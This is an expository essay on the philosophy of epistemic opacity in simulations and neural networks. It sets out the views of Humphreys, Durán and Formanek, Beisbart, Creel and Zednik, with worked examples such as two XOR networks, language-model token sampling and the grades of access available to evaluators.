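# Epistemic Access to the Internal Elements of Computational Systems

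## Computational systems, their internal elements, and what access to them means

Epistemic access to a computational system is the ability to know what goes on inside it and to use that knowledge. Philosophers of science first studied this problem in computer simulations, such as climate models, and later extended it to machine learning, where no person wrote out the system's inner workings. A system's internal elements are any parts, states, steps or variables that a description of the system can single out, such as a line of code, a number held in memory halfway through a calculation, or a pattern across thousands of such numbers. Its *epistemically relevant* elements are those a person must know to justify, explain, predict or change what the system does. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to anyone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Which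 elements are relevant is disputed.

### Algorithms, programs and runs

An algorithm is an abstract procedure. Long division, for example, is the same algorithm whoever carries it out. A program is a particular text that makes a machine carry out an algorithm, and quite different programs can carry out the same algorithm. A run is one execution of a program on one machine with one set of inputs.

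One of these levels can fail while the others work correctly. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the results of two standard software packages that computed the same function. They found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed, although the mathematics was correct. A run can also go wrong, as in Creel's example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. This would be hard to discover by studying only the algorithm and the code. The narrow definition of a simulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) covers only a particular implementation on a particular computer, in a particular language and with a particular compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions),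 since changing any of these often changes the result.

### Neural networks and how they produce text

In an ordinary program, a person has written the steps. The developers of a neural network choose only its general layout, a learning procedure and the examples to learn from. The learning procedure then sets the numbers the network uses to compute its output.

The building block of a network is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. (Engineers usually count the bias among the weights.) *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, and an S-shaped function turns this into 0.70, which is the unit's activation. Different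 inputs would give a different activation, but the weights would stay the same. An even simpler function, and perhaps the most common one, is max(0, z), which returns the sum z if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network arranges many units in layers, so that the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers only because they lie in the middle.

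Training sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate a single step with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary that they cut down to four words. The network turns the text into activations, layer after layer, and ends with a score (a *logit*) for each word it could add:

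| Candidate word | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The probabilities come from the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. A sampling routine then picks a word. If it always picked the most likely word, it would pick "all" every time, and longer texts would be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The routine adds the chosen word to the text, and the system repeats the calculation for the next word.

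So the same weights and prompt can produce "all" on one run and "the" on the next. The model wrote "the" partly because the network gave that word a one-in-three chance, and partly because of a random draw outside the network.

In the first and largest stage of a language model's training, the right answer is the next word of an existing text. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to that word. If the next word is "all" and its assigned probability is 0.44, the error is about 0.82; at a probability of 0.95, it would be about 0.05. Later stages train the model on instructions with good responses, and on pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. All these stages change the weights, whereas a prompt of any length changes only the text the network starts from and, through it, the activations.

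### Reading a value and knowing what it contributes

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can read each one and, given an input, compute every activation and follow the calculation from the first layer to the last. Creel grants this, at least for smaller networks, but points out that an observer with the complete trace of an image classifier would still not know why it classified the picture correctly, or how much each unit contributed to the result. Even skilled people with full access to the system face the opacity that interests her, so it does not come from trade secrets or lack of training.

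Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives two reasons why a list of weights explains so little. First, weights act jointly and non-linearly, so the effect of each depends on the values of many others. Second, networks often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to single weights. He thinks that knowledge of these representations is then arguably far more relevant to an explanation than knowledge of the connections. He also notes that developers, who have the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation, because they need to show that a system does what it should or repair it when it does not.

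Epistemic access therefore requires more than the ability to read a value. A developer who can print out a billion weights but cannot say what any of them is for lacks epistemic access to them.

People look inside computational systems to understand, predict or control them, and these aims do not always require the same knowledge. *Understanding* a system means being able to explain why it gives one output rather than another, in terms that also apply to other cases. *Prediction* means saying in advance what it will do on an untried input. *Control* means being able to modify it so that its behaviour changes as intended and in no other way.

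One can have some of these without the others. Creel gives an example from political science, Ray Fair's 1978 model, which links a strong economy to the re-election of the party in power. The correlation is fairly robust, but critics would not accept it as a theory until someone explained the processes behind it. Prediction is even easier with a neural network, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on a given input and see what the network computes. This predicts the output for that input perfectly but doesn't explain it, and it doesn't show what the network would do with inputs that nobody thought to run.

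### Grades of access

A person needs access to an element to know what it contributes, and most people who deal with a large AI model have access to very little of it. It helps to describe access by what a person can read.

The lowest grade of access is to the text output. A user types "So long and thanks for" and sees "the". Some outside evaluators also see the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before its answer, but this too is output. The second grade adds the output probabilities, the 0.44 and 0.33 in the example. Someone who saw only the words would have to repeat the query about 380 times to estimate that 0.44 to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The third grade adds the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its probabilities for one particular input. The fourth adds the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the program that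 runs them can compute the activations and probabilities for any input. The last grade adds the training data and the code, from which one can learn how the weights got their values.

Access to a model and information about it can be given separately, so the levels of access do not form a single scale. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights but may keep the training data private. An evaluator may get a description of the data but no weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore treat information about a model separately from access to it, and give information its own levels. For training data, the lowest level is a list of excluded topics, a middle level is the share of material with both harmless and dangerous uses, and the highest is permission to query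 the datasets under supervision.

Outsiders can sometimes change a model's weights without seeing them, by using an interface to train the model further on their own data. An evaluator with full access can also overwrite activations in the middle of a calculation and see how the output changes.

Most of the literature sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. "Black-box" fairly consistently means access to inputs and outputs only, but the meaning of "grey-box" varies. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), it means that the system also returns some additional information, such as output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues also include access to activations and training on custom data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents, uses the term only for a firm that deploys somebody else's model and holds the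 logs, prompts and records of tool use but cannot see the internals. That proposal also includes the training data and the process that produced the model in white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count them separately. A claim about what "grey-box access" can show is therefore hard to assess without knowing which elements the writer means. Two plainer terms avoid most of this ambiguity. *Output-only access* lets a person query a system and read its replies, and *internal access* lets a person read or change its weights and activations.

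Developers have internal access to their own models, but outsiders mostly do not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products, and Charnock and colleagues find that external evaluators often have to work from outputs alone. Outsiders can get internal access by downloading an open-weight model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* notes that one can inspect the internal workings of such a model, but that using the information is challenging.

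### Two networks that agree

The gap between reading and knowing appears even in networks small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which can be off (0) or on (1). It should output 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the early, simple kind can compute it. A network with a hidden layer of two units can compute it easily.

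Network A is a solution that Jurafsky and Martin take from an earlier textbook:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Network B does the job with other weights:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

When both inputs are on, the sum in Network A is 2, so h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. In Network B the two inputs cancel, both hidden units stay at 0, and so does the output. The full set of cases is short:

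| x1, x2 | A: h1, h2 | A: y | B: h1, h2 | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Someone with output-only access could not tell the networks apart on these four inputs, but their hidden units compute different things. In Network A, h1 seems to count the inputs that are on, and h2 seems to stand for "both are on". The output is the count, minus 2 when both are on. In Network B, h1 seems to stand for "only the first is on" and h2 for "only the second is on", and the output is 1 if either holds. The two hidden layers also lose different information. Network A has the same activations for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so its hidden units don't show which input was on. Network B has different activations for those two cases but the same activations for 0, 0 and 1, 1, so its hidden units don't distinguish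 "neither" from "both".

The −2 in Network A is an element that anyone can read off the page. To see that it corrects the output when both inputs are on, a reader has to work out what h1 and h2 do across all four inputs, which takes a minute. Nobody can draw up such a table for a model with billions of weights, and even if somebody did, the hidden units might not have such simple descriptions.

How much of this a person needs to know depends at least partly on their purpose. The two columns of outputs are enough to predict what either network will do on the four inputs. An explanation of why Network A returns 0 when both inputs are on has to mention something like the count and its correction, and that explanation would be false of Network B. Someone who wants Network B to stop responding when only the second input is on can hold its h2 at zero, but Network A has no hidden unit that responds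 only in that case. Someone might also want to know how training arrived at one set of weights rather than the other, or might decide that a system with a long enough record of right answers needs no inspection.

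## Humphreys's view: every step that justifies the result

Paul Humphreys set a very demanding standard for what a person has to know about a computation to justify its result. A scientist who accepts a result because a computer produced it should be able to say why the route to that result was sound. His book *Extending Ourselves* (2004) treats a process as transparent when a person can break it down into steps and find each one acceptable. Most computer simulations fail this test. Humphreys's reason, quoted in Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021), is that most of the steps between a simulation's initial and final states are "not open to direct inspection and verification".

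The process Humphreys has in mind is a run of the program. His definition of a core simulation, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a concrete device that works out the solutions to a model over time. He later added that a code file is not a simulation until a machine runs it.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was answering two philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He thought that they raise a large one. Before the 1940s, scientists had no way to automate the path from a theory to its application so completely that nobody could follow the details. Now they do, and people have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities. Two definitions state the difficulty:

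- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if it has at least one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Both definitions are relative to an agent, so the same process can be opaque to one person and transparent to another. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser describes how Prony organised human computers during the French Revolution to produce giant mathematical tables. Each computer had to understand only her own step, while a master mathematician could in principle check every step. Humphreys sees some likeness between such divided work and a simulation, but holds that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce the process of a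 simulation. Beisbart suggests that philosophers who call simulations opaque without naming an agent mean opaque to a scientist of average ability.

The first definition includes a time because people learn. A process that is opaque to a student in her first year may be transparent to her in her third. The second omits time because, as San Pedro explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, an agent's knowledge can improve while her nature stays the same. Time also matters to someone who has to act. Humphreys remarks that a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, builds a deadline into the definition of opacity: a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot follow its steps in a timely manner.

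Because of the word "all", one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. A person might be able to check any single step she chose, but the process would still be opaque to her if she could never check them all. Humphreys mentions in a footnote that readers can define partial and full opacity for themselves.

He says much less about what "epistemically relevant" means. In the same footnote, he says that relevance depends on the kind of process, and most of his remaining guidance comes from an analogy with mathematical proof.

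### The analogy with a proof

One mathematician may consider a step relevant to justifying a theorem, while another would leave it out as trivial. According to Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, the key to the analogy is that mathematicians can survey a proof, and that surveying it gives them their justification for the theorem.

Beisbart recounts the history of this idea of surveying. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. He argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ) was not surveyable, because a computer had to show that more than 1,000 configurations each had a certain property. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken did survey the configurations, with a computer's help. One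 could defend simulations in the same way, but this only helps someone who already has grounds to trust the checking program, and nobody has inspected all of that program's steps either.

Network A is transparent by the standard of a surveyable proof. It performs seven operations for each input: two additions, two subtractions, two comparisons with zero and one doubling. Anyone can check these in under a minute and is then justified in accepting the output.

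### Why Humphreys gave up the demand for transparency

Many simulations are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to reach the final state is to go through the steps. In a thought experiment that Durán quotes from *Extending Ourselves*, such a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Humphreys inferred that the opacity comes from practical constraints, above all the need for speed, and not from the steps themselves. Since people cannot avoid that need, he concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He left open what should replace it. Durán proposes computational reliabilism, the view that the reliability of the process can justify trust in its results.

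Humphreys holds that what a person could do with unlimited time has little bearing on what scientists can know. He therefore rejects the idealisation behind the objection that a process is not *essentially* opaque if it would be transparent in slow motion. Frigg and Reiss imagined a future computer that calculates every state in no time, which he calls a philosophical fantasy.

### Relevant elements as steps of an argument

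In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) try to make the definitions precise. They argue that a process with *epistemically* relevant elements must be a justification, with premises, steps and a conclusion, and not just a chain of causes. On their account, the relevant elements are the steps of that justification.

To know the steps, an agent must have access to them and be able to survey them. She lacks access if the machine generates and discards them faster than she can take them in. She cannot survey them if there are too many to check against the rules in the time she has. As Durán and Formanek word it, a process is opaque to an agent who lacks access *and* cannot survey, but either failure should be enough, since they themselves discuss an agent who has full access and still cannot check everything. The developer of a large language model, for example, can record every activation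 in a run but could not live long enough to check the record.

Durán and Formanek use a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, to show that some steps need no checking. Its sum output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so it computes the same function as Networks A and B. Someone who knows how a half-adder works may take its result as justified without retracing what happens inside it. Likewise, a programmer who knows the basic logic of her processor and writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world" can justify every step of the run, so it is not opaque to her. Background knowledge shortens the list of relevant steps, so the list differs from person to person, as it does with proofs. But knowing how half-adders work in general doesn't rule out a failure in a particular run, such as when cosmic rays flip bits in Creel's balloon-borne telescope.

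Durán and Formanek also ask what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. Logical impossibility is too strong, because the idea of a person who knows every step contains no contradiction. Metaphysical impossibility would require an agreed account of an agent's essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. Physical impossibility depends on the physical theory one adopts. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if nobody with finite time, space and mental capacities could justify its steps.

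Julian Newman objects that this opacity is avoidable. He considers it a symptom of bad engineering, because well-designed software has a modular structure that lets engineers find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity, because a module hides details from the programmer who uses it, even though those details are essential at a lower level. Newman's objection is even weaker for neural networks, because no engineer has divided their learned computation into modules.

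### One token at one operation a second

On the common-sense reading, whether a process is essentially opaque depends largely on its size. A dense language model with 70 billion parameters (weights and biases) uses all of them to produce each token. Each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a single token takes roughly 140 billion operations. A person who checked one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 4,400 years to check them all.

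Even this covers only one run, and finding out how often a program goes wrong means considering the other runs it could make. Symons and Horner (2016), in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, estimate how many paths there are through a program of 1,000 lines with one if-then branch in every ten lines. Each of the 100 branches can double the number of paths, which gives about 10³⁰. They argue that sampling these paths would not reliably show how often the program goes wrong, because conventional statistics applies only if the errors follow the distribution of a random variable, and a finite sample cannot establish that they do.

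| Task, at one check a second | Checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, one input | 7 | 7 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model, one token | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4,400 years |
| The same model, a reply of 500 tokens | 7 × 10¹³ | 2.2 million years |
| Every path of a 1,000-line program | 10³⁰ | about 10¹³ lifetimes of the universe |

A million people could divide up the operations for one token and finish in less than two days, so Humphreys's remark about groups seems a little too strong, at least for short outputs. But like Prony's computers, each person would know only her own share, 140,000 operations, and would have to trust the others for the rest, so the run would still be opaque to every one of them.

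Beisbart points out that checking a simulation's steps gives only a *conditional* justification, because it shows that the outcome follows from the initial conditions and the assumptions of the model. In a climate model, many of those assumptions are physical equations supported by independent evidence. A language model has weights in their place, and there is no such evidence for a weight. A perfect check of the run on "So long and thanks for" would establish that the weights give "all" a probability of 0.44, but not that 0.44 is a good estimate or, if the prompt were a factual question, that the answer was true. For learned systems, this is arguably a more serious limitation of Humphreys's standard than the number of steps, because more time would not remove it.

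### Checking without understanding

Beisbart's first complaint about the definition is that it is unclear. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does in the computation, what value it produced or whether that value is right. The size of an element is also unclear, which creates a dilemma because the simulation does not count as opaque whether the elements are large or small. If they are large, such as the state of the whole model at a given time, they are plainly relevant, but there are few of them and scientists can read their values in the output. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

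Durán and Formanek's reconstruction avoids the dilemma, as Beisbart grants. If a relevant step is one that a person can check for correctness by hand, the steps have to be small, and then there are too many of them. His second complaint is that this makes opacity too narrow. Opacity then only means that nobody can verify a simulation by hand. Simulation scientists know this well and deal with it by testing their programs on problems with known solutions.

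To show what is missing, he imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. Susan may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next without grasping that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Similarly, someone could check all seven operations in the much smaller Network A without noticing that h2 is there to correct the count when both inputs are on. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

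Beisbart therefore goes back to the ordinary meaning of the word and defines opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. More exactly, an application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, who have set it up and run it for the first time, find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. His example is a prediction from the British climate model HadCM3 that the average sea level will rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can *know* why the model gives this figure, because they know its initial state and its dynamics and can make a good case that the program solves the equations closely enough. To *understand* why, they would also need to be able to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would bring it down to 0.32 metres. Such inferences are extremely difficult. Scientists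 can rerun the model with changes, but this takes a lot of computing time, and the experience they gain usually supports only qualitative inferences, such as that one quantity rises with another.

The point about computing time applies less to a language model, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can rerun it on an altered prompt in moments. It is still hard to work back from a different outcome to its cause. A developer who wants to change the reply to one question and keep all other replies the same cannot easily tell which weights to change.

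The best reply for Humphreys is that Susan already has what he was asking for. She has checked every step, so she is justified in believing that the outcome follows from the model, and understanding it is a further achievement. This seems right as a defence of Durán and Formanek's version of the definition. It is weaker as a defence of everything Humphreys wanted, because in the same paper he complains that people can neither know nor *understand* the details of a computation, and his definition covers only knowing. A definition he published with Ramón Alvarado in 2017, about representations that people cannot interpret, comes closer to Beisbart's.

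### Degrees of opacity

Beisbart's opacity comes in degrees, and San Pedro argues that Humphreys's does too. A process may be more opaque to a novice than to an expert, or less opaque to the same person once she has studied it. When opacity is essential, the agent's nature sets a lower limit on it, but scientists may still be able to reduce it towards that limit.

San Pedro's example is a swinging pendulum of length L. Its angle θ obeys the equation

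θ″ + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ″ is the rate at which the angular speed changes. Standard analytic methods do not solve this equation for swings of any size, so a computer has to approximate the motion numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. With θ in its place, the equation has an exact solution for a pendulum released from rest at angle θ₀:

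θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

A student can verify this on paper. Expert knowledge has replaced an opaque process with a transparent one, and San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque.

Humphreys considers the objection that someone who uses the formula is no longer running a computer simulation. He answers that simulation in a broad sense includes choosing and simplifying the model, and that computing a table of values from a formula is not very different from computing it numerically. He worries more about a second objection, that the expert knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the simplification has only moved the opacity.

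Humphreys could accept most of this. San Pedro acknowledges that the original definitions leave room for degrees, and Humphreys wrote in 2009 that an analytic solution would make the opacity between a model and its application disappear. The pendulum became transparent only because the question became narrower. θ exceeds sin θ by about 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees but by 21 per cent at 60 degrees, so anyone interested in large swings still needs the simulation. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a language model will write. San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity. The share of steps that someone has checked would be a poor measure, since an error in one unchecked step may ruin the result or make no difference to it.

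### Opacity that does not come from the agent

Degrees of opacity still depend on what an agent can do, but Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity does not. He writes that the usual accounts trace opacity to a lack of technical skill, to bad practice or, in Humphreys's case, to the agent's nature. He holds that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from these limitations nor changes when they do, so they cannot explain it.

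Symons and Horner's work gives this claim some support. They extend their argument to a "post-human" agent limited only by mathematics, the speed of light and the finite lifetime of the universe. Even if each test took only as long as light takes to travel one metre, testing every path of the 1,000-line program would take about 10⁴ lifetimes of the universe. When every finite agent fails at a task, the size of the task seems to explain the failure better than the nature of any particular agent does.

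Humphreys has a good reply to this case. Being finite is still a limitation of agents, and the X in his definitions can stand for any agent, including a post-human one, so opacity to everyone is opacity to each X.

The reply works less well for a run that leaves no trace. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a bit and the machine overwrites it a moment later. An investigator who arrives the next day cannot recover that step, however fast she thinks and however much she can remember. The run is opaque to her under Humphreys's first definition, because she does not know a relevant element of it. But her nature is not the reason, so the second definition, which refers only to the agent's nature, gives the wrong explanation. The difference affects the remedy, since better training and faster checking can help an agent who has too many steps to check, but only a machine that keeps fuller records can preserve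 a step that would otherwise be lost.

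## The pluralist view: relevance depends on the level and on who is asking

Pluralists hold that a computational system has no single list of epistemically relevant elements, because different gaps in knowledge need different remedies. Creel sorts the elements by level, into those of the algorithm, the code and the run. Zednik sorts them by who wants to know and why. Both start from Humphreys's work on opacity, but neither gives the steps of a run the priority he does.

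### Algorithm, code and run

In Creel's terms, a system is *functionally* transparent if people can know its algorithm, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

She thinks Humphreys gave up on transparency too quickly. Scientists need it to explain their results and to detect artefacts, behaviours that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. Often they have no other way to check a computed result. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Some physicists therefore object to leaving the choice to a neural network if nobody could reconstruct how it chose.

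Her example of a system that lacks functional transparency is the climate model, which combines sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Modellers adjust the whole model each time they add a part. Many of these adjustments are *kludges*, local patches that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. A modeller can say that a cloud module improves the treatment of raindrop formation, but she cannot explain a kludge in this way. The model may seem to follow a tidy algorithm when the patches have in fact changed that algorithm.

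Creel takes this case from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who argued in 2010 that no method could make certain complex climate models transparent. By their criterion, modellers understand a simulation when they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) take a similar criterion from Winsberg's later work and use it to assess simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers compared the simulations with eleven observed facts. No model with standard assumptions matched all eleven, though two models matched every fact except the two about how the source varies over time. Six models with less usual assumptions matched all eleven at first, but each failed at least once when the astronomers ran it for longer. Doboszewski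 and Elder call these models opaque because scientists cannot confidently tell which features account for the successes and failures. They acknowledge that failing a test does not make a model opaque.

The two cosmology packages that the Dark Energy Survey's scientists compared, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (written mainly in Fortran), lacked structural transparency. The comparison showed that something was wrong, but someone had to examine the code to trace the errors to the numerical integration. Creel adds a more everyday case, in which a programmer passes data to one of Python's ready-made integration functions and it returns a number without performing the calculation she had in mind. Rereading her own code may not reveal the mistake, because someone else wrote the function and it doesn't do what she expects.

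Scientists need run transparency to find the bits that cosmic rays flip in a balloon-borne telescope. Balloon experiments use circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

The same thing could happen to Network A, which computes its output as y = h1 − 2·h2. Computers usually store the sign of a weight like −2 in a single bit. If a cosmic ray flipped that bit, the weight would become +2, and the network would output 4 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. For the other three inputs, h2 is zero, so the outputs would still be right. Someone who knew the algorithm and had the original weights could not explain the 4 without looking at the machine's memory.

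### Why one kind of transparency does not give the others

Humphreys expected that breaking a model down into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm. Creel replies that such a breakdown is almost always available but often reveals little. A modeller can always trace a program's path of execution, and most code is already divided into functions with specific tasks. But the modeller may know what each function does and still not understand how the functions interact or how much each contributes to the result.

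Creel claims that each kind of transparency can occur without either of the others, but it is doubtful that structural transparency can occur without knowledge of the algorithm. If structural transparency means understanding how the code brings about an algorithm, a person who has it must already know which algorithm that is. The closest Creel comes to a counterexample is an image classifier that an observer can trace completely without knowing why it succeeds. But this observer can only follow the code, and Creel says elsewhere that structural transparency requires more than being able to read it. Her cases do show that reading the parts does not reveal the algorithm, that knowing the algorithm does not reveal errors in the code, and that neither reveals what happened in a particular run. This is enough to support her practical advice to work out which kind of transparency a problem requires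 before trying to increase it.

Creel also rejects a popular definition by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. He calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce a prediction. She prefers this to Humphreys's account because it sets a time limit and counts calculations rather than lines of code. But she objects that being able to trace one path does not make a system transparent. A vast program might respond to one faulty input by immediately printing an error message. Anyone could follow that path, but they would learn almost nothing about the rest of the program.

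This can happen even in Network A. For the inputs 0 and 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. Someone who traced only this path might conclude that h2 is unnecessary, because it contributes nothing here. Without h2, however, the network would output 2 when both inputs are 1.

Lipton could require that a person be able to trace every path through a program. But even a short program can have far too many paths to trace, and Creel argues that a person would need a map of the program's parts and their interactions to follow them all and know that none is missing. That map is the more complete form of knowledge because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

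For a large neural network, even a map is not enough, because the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Developers know the learning algorithm well but lack functional transparency for the learned one.

Two techniques she discusses provide part of what is missing. LIME is a program that explains one decision of a classifier by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on similar cases. For a medical diagnosis, it might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as evidence for flu. Creel counts this as functional transparency about a single decision. The classifier never builds such a linear model, so the list would be of little use to an engineer looking for a fault in how the classifier works, but it could still alert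 a doctor to a strange correlation, such as one between toe injuries and short-sightedness.

The other technique is visualisation. Google researchers took an image of random noise and repeatedly used an image classifier to choose which of two random changes made it look more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with parts of human arms attached, and the researchers suspected that the training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel classes this as run transparency. Since the pictures do not concern any particular classification, this makes more sense if the run is the training run, whose input photographs contained many arms.

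### Different roles, different questions

A doctor and an engineer can need different information about the same diagnosis. This difference is central to Zednik's account, which keeps Humphreys's definition of opacity and adds the definition of relevance that it lacks. An element may be a step in turning inputs into outputs or a momentary change in the system's state. An element is epistemically relevant if an agent knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the system's output.

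Taken literally, this would make opacity impossible, because the agent would already know every relevant element. Zednik presumably means an element that she *could* cite if she knew it, since he later describes people who lack relevant knowledge. He deliberately leaves "explain" broad. An explanation may cite the magnetisation of a piece of hardware, a string of binary digits, or the goal that the string represents. He considers all of these legitimate, but not equally useful to everyone.

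His main example is a system that assesses loan applications. It has learned from the income, age, address and repayment record of earlier borrowers, and it gives each new applicant a risk score. The roles come from a classification by Richard Tomsett and colleagues:

| Role | Person | What the person needs to know | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bank teller | The format of the inputs and which output to pass on | A date of birth in the wrong format produces a meaningless score |
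| Executor | Back-office employee | That a score of 0.794 means high risk | The bank makes a bad decision |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision | She may be unable to use her legal right to an explanation |
| Data-subject | Earlier borrower | Which of his personal data the bank used for training | He cannot use his legal right to information |
| Examiner | Regulator | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk | Discrimination goes undetected |
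| Creator | Software engineer | Which internal variables lead from input to output | She cannot efficiently correct the system |

Zednik describes these differences more generally using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation for information-processing systems. (Creel also drew on Marr for her algorithmic and hardware levels.) *What* a system does is compute a function f from input states to output states. *Why* it does this is a question about its environment. The inputs and outputs represent things in the world, such as a person's income and her likelihood of repaying a loan, and a regularity f′ connects those things. One answers a why-question by showing how f corresponds to f′. *How* the system computes f is a question about the intermediate states and steps, and *where* it does so is a question about physical components.

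Tellers mostly ask what the system does, and engineers ask how and sometimes where. Executors, examiners and applicants mostly ask why. Zednik concludes that many people who want a system to be transparent need to look at the environment in which it learned or now operates, rather than inside the system.

He illustrates the point with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network's answers depend on the weather, but does not need to know what its hidden units compute.

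Someone may still have to look inside the system to find this out for her. Zednik suggests a heatmap, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. The method he describes works backwards through the network from its activations and weights, so it requires internal access even though the answer concerns clouds. The heatmap also helps only if people recognise what the highlighted pixels show. In other cases, a person could answer a why-question by varying the inputs, such as by changing only the birthplace on a loan application. Zednik's result is therefore about what the explanation contains, not how much access an examiner needs to obtain it.

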